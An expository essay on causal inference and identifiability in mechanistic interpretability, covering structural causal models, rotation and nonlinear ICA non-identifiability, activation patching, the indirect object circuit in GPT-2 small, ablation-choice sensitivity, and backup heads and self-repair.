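# Causal inference and identifiability in mechanistic interpretability: what a method recovers from a language model, and when the answer is unique

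## Estimands, interventions and identifiability in a network whose weights are known

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Its results are usually claims about parts of the network, such as that certain components find the name that completes a sentence, or that a direction in the network's internal numbers encodes sentiment. These claims are causal because they imply that changing the part would change the output. Statisticians and economists developed causal inference for questions about medicines and wages, and its vocabulary can be used to state such claims exactly. Identifiability theory, a related area of mathematics, deals with whether a different answer would have fitted the same evidence equally well.

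Language models are an unusual subject for theories of causal inference and identifiability because anyone who has the weights can compute every number that the model computes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) concede in *Causal Abstraction* that in this sense researchers already have all the low-level causal facts. Millière and Buckner (2024) add in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* that one could write out the whole model as a single composite function and still have no explanation of its behaviour on a given prompt. Researchers still need a shorter description in terms that people can follow. Most of the problems with uniqueness arise because the weights do not supply that description.

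### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. Each vector starts a running sum, called the residual stream, at its token's position. A stack of layers then adds to these streams. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use widely, has twelve layers. Within a layer, the attention heads act first. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted sum of linear transformations of their streams to the current stream. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, called a neuron, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, a final matrix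 turns the stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts these into probabilities for the next token.

If one leaves out some rescaling steps, layer $l$ does this to the stream $h$ at a given position:

$$m^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \sum_k \text{head}_{l,k}, \qquad h^{(l)} = m^{(l)} + \text{MLP}_l\big(m^{(l)}\big)$$

An activation is any vector the network computes at a given layer and token position. Every component takes its input from the residual stream, a running sum, and adds its output back to it, so a head in the second layer can affect the logits directly or through later components. There are therefore a great many routes through even a small model.

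### The network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables with a function for each that computes it from its direct causes. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

$$V_i = f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes ("parents") of $V_i$, and $U_i$ for influences from outside the model. An epidemiologist has to argue for the graph of causes and usually never learns the functions. A network has both in its code. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, spell out the match: the variables are the activations, the functions are the operations of the layers, and the graph is the network's computation graph. The outside influence is the prompt, which comes from whatever distribution the researcher picks to represent the behaviour under study. Text generation often involves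 random sampling as well, and then the random seed is a second outside influence.

An intervention, usually written $do(V = v)$, sets a variable $V$ to a chosen value $v$ while the rest of the computation runs as usual. In the formal definition Geiger and colleagues use, the intervention replaces the variable's function with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged.

Setting a variable to a value is different from selecting the runs in which it already had that value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a toy example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output $Y$ is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Suppose $X$ is 1 half the time. In the runs where $A = 0$, $Y$ is always 0, because $A = 0$ only when $X = 0$. Under $do(A = 0)$, $Y$ is still 1 half the time, because $B$ still copies $X$. The same holds for $do(B = 0)$. Someone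 who switched off one node at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though switching off both makes $Y$ always 0.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies them to language models. Its running example is refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request. Here $y$ denotes whether the model refuses, and $h$ denotes the activations at some layer.

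| Level | Question about the model | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | $p(y \mid h)$ against $p(y)$ |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often it refuses? | $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ against $p(y)$ |
| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, where it complied, would it have refused with different activations? | $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$ |

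Evidence from one level does not settle a question on the next. The standard associational tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A sensitive enough apparatus could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Joshi and colleagues point out that, in the refusal case, earlier layers might encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusals.

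Probes can also succeed where there is no learned computation to find. In an experiment from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than random guessing from every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Their test did not distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend. The experiment shows that random guessing was the wrong baseline, but it used only 1,000 sentences, so it is weak evidence that BERT computes nothing about sentiment.

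Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps: infer from the observed run the outside factors that produced it, change the variable, and recompute the output with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that experiments which overwrite activations carry out only the second step, because they lack a structural model to support the other two. This seems too strong for questions about activations. The researcher has the prompt and can store the seed, so there are no outside factors left to infer, and the network's own functions are the structural model. Rerunning the same prompt and seed with one activation changed therefore gives the counterfactual output for that prompt. The objection is more serious when the question is about a variable that the researcher has introduced. Answering "Would the model have refused if its harmfulness variable had been on?" requires a rule for reading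 that variable off the activations, and the weights contain no label identifying the right rule.

### Estimand, estimator, equivalence class

An estimand is the exact quantity a researcher wants to learn, stated before any procedure for computing it. An example is the average fall in the logit of the correct name, over all sentences of a certain template, when the output of one attention head is set to zero. An estimator is a procedure that approximates the estimand from finite data, such as taking the mean over 500 sampled sentences. Sampling more sentences brings the estimate closer to the estimand. Replacing the head's output with its average value instead of zero changes the estimand, and the result may be larger or smaller, so two papers that report "the effect of head 9" can disagree without either being wrong.

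The set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart is an equivalence class. A quantity is identifiable when the evidence and the stated assumptions fix it, so that no rival value fits equally well. For a statistical model with parameters $\theta$, the textbook condition is that different parameters always imply different distributions of the observable data:

$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

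More data from the same experiments reduces estimation error, but it cannot distinguish between explanations in the same equivalence class, meaning those that predict the same results for every experiment in the study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates this problem from two others that can look similar. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind may fit badly, or the quantity measured may not be the one the claim is about.

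The same work extends the definition of identifiability from parameters to explanations. A researcher fixes a distribution $\mu$ over causal questions $q$, a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, and a measure $D$ of the error between the network's true answer $q(\mathfrak{C})$ and the answer $S_e(q)$ that explanation $e$ gives. The expected error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big]$$

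and the task is identifiable if exactly one explanation minimises it, apart from symmetries that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

In the toy system with two copying nodes, let the admissible explanations be circuits, meaning subsets of the nodes, with every node outside the circuit set to 0. If a circuit only has to match each input to its output, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all give the right output every time, and the empty circuit is wrong half the time. A preference for small circuits removes {A, B} and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. No tie-breaker that treats the nodes alike can resolve it, because swapping them does not change the system. Suppose a circuit must also predict the effects of interventions. Under $do(A = 1)$ the real output is always 1, but the circuit {B} does not include $A$, so it predicts that the output copies the input, which is wrong whenever $X = 0$. Likewise, $do(B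 = 1)$ eliminates {A}. This leaves only {A, B}, which the preference for small circuits had removed.

If at least one admissible explanation is exactly right, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. The right questions to add are obvious in a system with two nodes, but in a large model, where a backup pathway may come into play only on certain prompts, finding the interventions that separate the candidate explanations is an open problem.

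### Two senses of identification

Researchers use "identification" for two questions that can have very different answers in mechanistic interpretability. In econometrics and medicine, the question is mostly whether the effect of a treatment can be computed from the available data. In latent variable theory, it is whether only one set of parameters or hidden variables fits the data.

The effect of a drug is hard to identify because each patient either takes it or does not, and nobody sees the other outcome. If doctors give the drug mainly to the sickest patients, a plain comparison of the two groups can make a good drug look harmful. Lin and Liu (2026) recount in *Position* that econometricians state the assumptions under which a comparison does give the effect. One is unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same observed characteristics, who receives the treatment is unrelated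 to how they would fare with or without it. Another is that treating one person does not affect anyone else's outcome.

For an intervention on a network, both assumptions hold by construction. The experimenter sets the activation, so no hidden factor determines its value, and one prompt's run has no influence on the next. The experimenter can also run a prompt, reset the network, and run the same prompt again with a single activation changed. This gives both outcomes for the same case, which is impossible in a clinical trial. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure and manipulate the small-scale variables exactly. The effect of the intervention is identifiable, but estimates still have sampling error over prompts, and the experimenter still has to choose the replacement value.

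This access helps much less with the second kind of identification. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a component's indirect effect on the output is identifiable, but a large effect does not identify the component as the *locus* of the mechanism, because other components may suffice for the same behaviour. The weights determine every effect of every activation, but not a unique way to group activations into variables or what those variables stand for.

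Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to disclose their assumptions as econometricians do, under the motto "Validation is not identification." Their comparison with econometrics needs some adjusting, because the assumption economists argue about most holds automatically here. The assumptions they list for interpretability still need support, for example that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, or that a learned set of features matches the model's true ones. These concern the high-level description, and good scores on an intervention experiment do not establish them. By Joshi and colleagues' count, though, about half the claims in a sample of published papers can be read as going further than their evidence.

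### A network and its rotated copy

A small calculation shows how two descriptions can agree on every output and disagree about what each variable means. Take an activation with two coordinates. In the original network, suppose, the first tracks the sentiment of the prompt and the second its formality. The next layer multiplies by a matrix $W$. To build a copy, rotate the activation by about 53 degrees with a matrix $R$, which only requires changing the weights that write to it, and give the next layer the matrix $W' = WR^{\top}$, which undoes the rotation:

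$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2.2 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second prompt below differs from the first only in formality.

| | Original | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, casual prompt | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Output | (7, 0) | (7, 0) |
| Activation, formal prompt | (2, 3) | (−1.2, 3.4) |
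| Output | (9, −4) | (9, −4) |
| Output, casual prompt, first coordinate set to 0 | (1, −2) | (6.6, −0.88) |

The two networks give the same outputs on these prompts and on all others. But the change in formality moves one coordinate in the original and both in the copy, so "the first coordinate is sentiment" is true only of the original. Interventions on single coordinates also give different results in the two networks, as the last row shows. The copy still has a sentiment variable, but it lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing that component from the copy's activation gives (1, −2), as in the original.

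A researcher can look up the coordinates in which a network stores its numbers, but its computation need not be simple in those coordinates. In the copy, for example, each of the two neurons responds to a blend of sentiment and formality. The residual stream of a transformer is close to this situation, because the components that read from it and write to it begin and end with a matrix that could absorb a rotation. The hidden neurons of an MLP are different, because a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately ties the computation to particular axes. If the layer first replaces negative numbers with zero, as one common nonlinear function does, the copy's activation for the formal prompt becomes (0, 3.4) and its output (10.2, −1.36), while the original still gives (9, −4). The nonlinearity rules out a free rotation, but it does not make those axes meaningful to a human reader.

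Joshi and colleagues describe an ambiguity that goes beyond rotations. It arises in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into hidden variables and then rebuilds the input from them. Let $r$ be the compressing half and $q$ the rebuilding half. For any invertible function $a$, the pair $q \circ a$ and $a^{-1} \circ r$ rebuilds every input just as well, because $a$ and its inverse cancel. A low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence for one set of hidden variables over a version of it transformed by an invertible function.

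### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Two theorems show that assuming the hidden variables are statistically independent of one another is not enough to identify them uniquely from the data. Joshi and colleagues cite these theorems as the basis for their scepticism about unsupervised methods.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved the first in 1999, in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*. They considered data that an unknown nonlinear function has mixed out of independent sources, and showed that one can always construct independent components from such data, whatever the true sources were. With two observed variables, the first component is the rank of $x_1$, meaning the fraction of cases that fall below it. The second is the rank of $x_2$ among the cases that share the same $x_1$. These two components are independent of each other and together determine the data. Starting from $x_2$ instead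 gives a second, generally different solution, and the data provide no basis for choosing between either solution and the true sources.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello and colleagues proved a companion result under an even stronger assumption, that the researcher knows the exact distribution of the true independent variables. There are still infinitely many ways to mix those variables so that each new one depends on all the old ones, while the joint distribution stays the same. If two independent bell-curve variables have equal spread, their joint distribution is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. The 53-degree rotation from the example therefore yields two variables that are again independent and bell-shaped. For other distributions, one first stretches each variable into a bell curve,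 then rotates, then undoes the stretch.

Both results assume that the mixing function may be any smooth invertible function, and that the data are a plain sample without labels, interventions or a record of the conditions behind each observation. If either assumption is dropped, the conclusion can fail. For example, if the mixing is linear and at most one source has a normal distribution, independence does recover the sources, up to their order and scale. Joshi and colleagues group the other ways to recover the sources under interventions, natural variation across contexts, and built-in restrictions such as sparsity. The theorems therefore leave open the possibility that a method has found the right hidden variables in a language model, but they imply that any such success depended on some assumption beyond the fit to the data, and that researchers should be able to name it. Variation in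 the data also limits what a method can recover, since no method can separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the sample.

### The linear representation hypothesis and the grades of ambiguity

The restriction that interpretability researchers rely on most is the linear representation hypothesis, which assumes that a network encodes concepts in linear subspaces of activation space. In the simplest version, a concept corresponds to a direction $v$, and the product $v^{\top}h$ rises and falls with the concept. The hypothesis is a large gain for identifiability because it rules out the more extreme nonlinear transformations of the activations, but nobody has derived it from the architecture of trained networks. Researchers can partly test it by measuring how much error remains when an explanation uses only linear features. Some concepts seem to need a subspace of several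 dimensions, and probes trained on different datasets can then return different directions, each capturing part of the same concept. The hypothesis also does not determine the axes, since a network and its rotated copy satisfy it equally well.

A method therefore always recovers the variables up to some family of transformations. These are the usual families, from the weakest guarantee to the strongest, where $h$ and $h'$ are two answers that fit equally well.

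| Fixed up to | Relation | What the answers have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | $h' = \varphi(h)$ | The total information, in no particular form |
| A linear map | $h' = Ah$ | Whatever a linear probe can read |
| Blocks | $h' = Ah$, where $A$ mixes coordinates only within groups | The subspace that belongs to each group |
| Permutation and scaling | $h' = PDh$, where $D$ rescales and $P$ reorders | The meaning of each coordinate |

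The rotated copy falls in the second row. Theoretical results place some pairs of language models there too, because under certain conditions two models with identical next-token predictions must have representations that agree up to a linear map. A copy that only swapped the two coordinates and doubled them would belong in the last row. Its activations for the two prompts would be (2, 4) and (6, 4), so a change in formality would still change only one number.

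How strong a guarantee one needs depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a linear guarantee (with a constant shift allowed) is enough for a yes-or-no classifier, that pushing a model's output towards some trait requires the guarantee for blocks, and that editing a single piece of stored knowledge requires the one in the last row. They leave open which guarantee suffices in practice. Even the guarantee in the last row doesn't determine the size or sign of each coordinate, so a statement such as "this feature is twice as active as that one" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses the units.

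## Activation patching and the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Causal mediation analysis splits an effect into the part that passes through some intermediate variable and the part that does not. In a standard medical example, a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects the disease. A doctor may want to know how much of the drug's effect on the disease comes through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) brought the method to language models, with attention heads and neurons as the intermediate variables.

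They studied gender bias. In their worked example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and with "he" 3.1% of the time. For "The man said that", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. They tracked the ratio of "he" to "she", which rose from about 0.14 to 13.1 when "man" replaced "nurse". To find how much of that rise passes through one component, they ran the nurse prompt with the component set to its value on the man prompt.

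### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $x$ be the original prompt, $x'$ the altered one, and $M(x)$ the value of some component on prompt $x$. Write $Y(x, m)$ for the output on prompt $x$ when the experimenter sets the component to $m$. The total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))$$

$$\mathrm{NDE} = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x))$$

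$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))$$

each averaged over prompts. (Vig and colleagues also divide by the baseline $Y(x, M(x))$, which makes the total effect in the nurse example about 93.) The formula for the indirect effect describes activation patching: replace an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measure the change in output. The average over a sample of prompt pairs therefore estimates the indirect effect in the population of pairs. "Direct" only means "by any route that avoids this component", so the direct effect of the prompt may still pass through every other head in the model.

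The experimenter can also patch the other way, running $x'$ and inserting $M(x)$. The output then falls by

$$Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x', M(x)) = \mathrm{TE} - \mathrm{NDE}$$

This equals the indirect effect only if the component does not interact with the rest of the network. Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect in their models, which they called surprising for a nonlinear system. In other cases the two directions of patching give very different answers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls them denoising and noising. Both use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a similar corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Denoising inserts clean activations into the corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour, and noising inserts corrupted activations into the clean run to see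 what breaks it.

### The search for the circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which studies how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 examples, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Their corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and none was the right answer.

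Patching a head changes the input to everything after it, so a large effect does not reveal the route. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate a route from a head to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the head set to its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Record what the receiver would compute from this.
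3. Run the clean prompt a last time, replace only the receiver's value with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute.

The researchers started with the final residual stream as the receiver, which picks out heads that affect the logits without going through another head. Three heads raised the logit difference and two lowered it. They then used the attention inputs of the three heads that raised it as receivers, found the heads that fed those inputs, and kept working backwards. The search ended with 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

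| Class | Heads | Role on the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", write where the first one stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce a similar signal with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
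| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Largely take over when the name movers are off |

Some of these roles have better support than path patching alone would give. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") seemed to send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position. Wang and colleagues built prompts that kept, scrambled or reversed each signal, then patched in the heads' outputs from those prompts. The logit difference was close to $2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$, where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $t$ is 1 for the original name signal, −1 for a reversed one and 0 for a random name. The average error was 7% of the baseline. With both signals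 reversed, the model preferred "John" by 3.16 logits. This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance, because random damage would be unlikely to make the model prefer the wrong name by about the predicted amount.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score a circuit $C$, Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads outside it and computed the average logit difference, $F(C)$. Knocking out meant replacing a head's output with its average over the corrupted prompts for the same template. They used three criteria, with $M$ now standing for the full model, $K$ for a set of heads in the circuit and $v$ for a single head:

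| Criterion | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ should be small | 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of 3.56 |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$ should be small for every $K$ | Small for random sets and whole classes, up to 3.09 for sets found by greedy search |
| Minimality | $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ should be large for some $K$, for each $v$ | At least 1% of 3.56 for every head |

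The 87% is often quoted without the other results. The circuit failed the hardest completeness test. For some sets of heads $K$, removing $K$ from both the circuit and the model left their performance almost as far apart as that of a working model and a broken one. One set found by the greedy search contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret the pattern. They also left every MLP running when they measured these scores. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer lowered the model's logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads do not perform the task by themselves.

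Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit, about half the size, with no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so two quite different circuits reproduce the model's average behaviour well and cannot be distinguished by faithfulness. Knocking out heads at random did distinguish them, because the small circuit lost much more performance than the model when the same heads were removed from both.

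### What the ablation, the metric and the prompts decide

Ablation is the general term for overwriting a component in order to remove its contribution, and the replacement value determines what the experiment measures. Zero ablation deletes everything, including information that is the same on every prompt. Wang and colleagues rejected it because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average. Their mean ablation removes the identity of the name but keeps the fact that a name belongs there. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the expected consequence, that a circuit needs more components to keep its performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Resample ablation, which is another name for noising, inserts the activation from a different prompt. In optimal ablation, as *MIB*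 (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines it, gradient descent finds the constant $a$ that does the least harm:

$$\arg\min_{a} \; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{D}, do(u = a)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss of the network $\mathcal{N}$ on the task data $\mathcal{D}$ and $u$ is the component's activation.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compared circuits of 400 to 500 edges for the indirect object task. Optimised circuits had a loss of 0.176 under optimal ablation, 0.264 under mean ablation and 1.779 under resampling. Random circuits had losses from 2.7 to 6.5. Optimised circuits beat random ones by a wide margin under every method, but their loss varied tenfold between methods.

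Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, made the most detailed study of this problem for the indirect object circuit. They listed six choices that define an ablation experiment, including the replacement value, the token positions and whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them. Seven earlier studies had each made a different combination of choices. When Miller and colleagues changed Wang's choices, the 87% moved a good deal:

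- Ablating connections instead of components gave substantially higher scores. At the token positions that the circuit specifies, which is the version closest to Wang's hypothesis, the median was well over 100%.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, clearly so for components but not significantly for connections.
- Ablating at every token position lowered the scores.
- Scores rose steadily with the number of corrupted prompts in the mean, and they differed with the order of the two names.

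A score over 100% means that something outside the circuit was lowering the logit difference. The averages also hid much of the variation between prompts. On single prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 89%, but the average of the ratios is 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had reported the ratio of the averages.

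Miller and colleagues then used a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. One connection in it carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Under resampling the connection is dispensable, and under zero ablation it is essential. Earlier work had scored three circuit-finding algorithms, all based on resampling, against the zero-ablation answer and found them imperfect. Against the resampling answer, with ablations on connections, all three were perfect. The "ground truth" had answered a different question. (In trained models such algorithms have a further problem, because the circuits they find can change when the data are resampled.)

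A later study makes some of these disagreements look less arbitrary. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat any replacement value as a dose on one scale. If a component takes the value $a$ on a prompt and $a'$ on its partner with the opposite answer, the dose of a replacement $v$ is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

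so $\lambda$ is 1 for the untouched model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when the partner's value replaces it. Take a neuron with values 3 and −3. Setting it to zero gives a dose of 0, which neatly removes the signal. With values 3 and 1, the dose is −2, and the same operation goes further than inserting the opposite answer. A study that zeroes many neurons mixes such doses without recording them. The scale applies only to the replacement value, so it does not resolve the disagreements about token positions, connections or averaging.

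The choice of metric also changes the estimand. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components mostly add to logits, whereas the effect on a probability depends on its starting value. Adding 2 to a logit raises a probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% only to 99.9%. The logit difference is unaffected by components that raise the logits of both names equally, such as those that detect that a name should come next. In denoising, however, a patch that damages the model can look like a partial repair because it can reduce the model's confidence in the wrong name.

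The choice of corrupted prompt determines which information the experiment can trace. If the clean prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and the corrupted prompt is "Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the answer changes from "Mary" to "John" but is still the second name. Patching therefore finds components that carry the name and misses those that carry only its position. Changing only the second "John" in the clean prompt to "Mary" changes both the answer's name and its position. With either pair, a null result is no evidence about whether a component carries information that the two prompts share.

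### Two toy circuits

Suppose two heads have activations $a$ and $b$, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Let the logit difference be $4\max(a, b)$ in an OR circuit, where either head suffices, and $4\min(a, b)$ in an AND circuit, which needs both.

| Experiment | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 4 | 4 |
| Clean run, A corrupted | 4 | 0 |
| Clean run, A and B corrupted | 0 | 0 |
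| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, A restored | 4 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, A and B restored | 4 | 4 |

Noising A has no effect in the OR circuit and destroys the behaviour in the AND circuit. Denoising A fully restores the behaviour in the OR circuit and restores none of it in the AND circuit. B gives the same results as A. The mediation formulas agree with these results. With the corrupted prompt as the starting point, the total effect is 4 in both circuits. In the OR circuit, A's indirect effect is 4 and the direct effect is also 4, because B alone can produce the full effect. In the AND circuit, both are 0. It would not make sense to conclude that all of the effect passes through A in the OR circuit, or that none of it does in the AND circuit.

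In the OR circuit, A is sufficient to restore the behaviour but not necessary, and {A} and {B} explain the clean output equally well, as the two copying nodes did in the earlier toy system. In the AND circuit, each head is necessary but not sufficient, so only {A, B} restores the behaviour. Sufficiency therefore does not imply uniqueness. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to circuits made of AND gates, OR gates and gates that add their inputs. The smallest faithful circuit contains every connection of the AND and adding gates but any one connection from each OR gate. With ten separate two-input OR gates, there are 1,024 equally small and equally faithful circuits.

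Denoising can also identify a late component as sufficient while missing the earlier computation it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head, which copies "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron, which combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone repairs the output, because its clean value already includes the information the head copied. Restoring the head alone has no effect if "Peace" is also corrupted.

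### Backup heads and self-repair

Trained models contain something like the OR circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had changed their contributions, and the researchers labelled the eight most influential of these as backups. The negative heads also reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, began to increase it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger but still modest loss of 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

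Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between attention layers in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They also found late MLP layers that lower the probability of the most likely token. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed part of the repair to the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream, and part to late neurons that counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

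Ahmad and colleagues now dispute this. They argue that nothing switches on after an ablation, because the compensating parts already push against the main signal in the intact model. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. As they varied the dose $\lambda$ on those neurons, the contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line:

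$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, the sign expected from compensation. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ±½ fairly well, with an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the law, all with negative slopes.

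The law helps explain "dormant backup". If $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, the component contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone, so it seems to switch on even though it follows the same linear response throughout. A single ablation measures only one point, which is not enough to distinguish a linear response from a switch. The evidence for the law is narrow, however. Ahmad and colleagues chose candidate components that had true-or-false words among the tokens those components promote or suppress. The response also flattens beyond $\lambda = -1$, and the researchers concede that other smooth curves might fit as well.

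### Overdetermined causes and tests in both directions

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these findings to an older philosophical debate. On the counterfactual theory of causation, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw preempts Billy's, which becomes a backup. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption and worries that methods that ablate one component at a time will miss both kinds of redundant cause.

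Mueller considers the objection that missing a few components is acceptable if it makes the search tractable. He answers that some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others, which would make the errors systematic. A second objection is that networks are continuous, so a redundant component should still have a small measurable effect. He replies that researchers usually apply a threshold to decide what belongs in a circuit, and a small effect can fall below it. The second objection still has some force because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, backups usually compensate only in part. In the results they cite from McGrath and colleagues, the repair restored about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation could still detect the original component through the remaining 30%, though it would miss the backup. Mueller also acknowledges that nobody has yet demonstrated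 simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in networks tend to add up rather than to be truly redundant.

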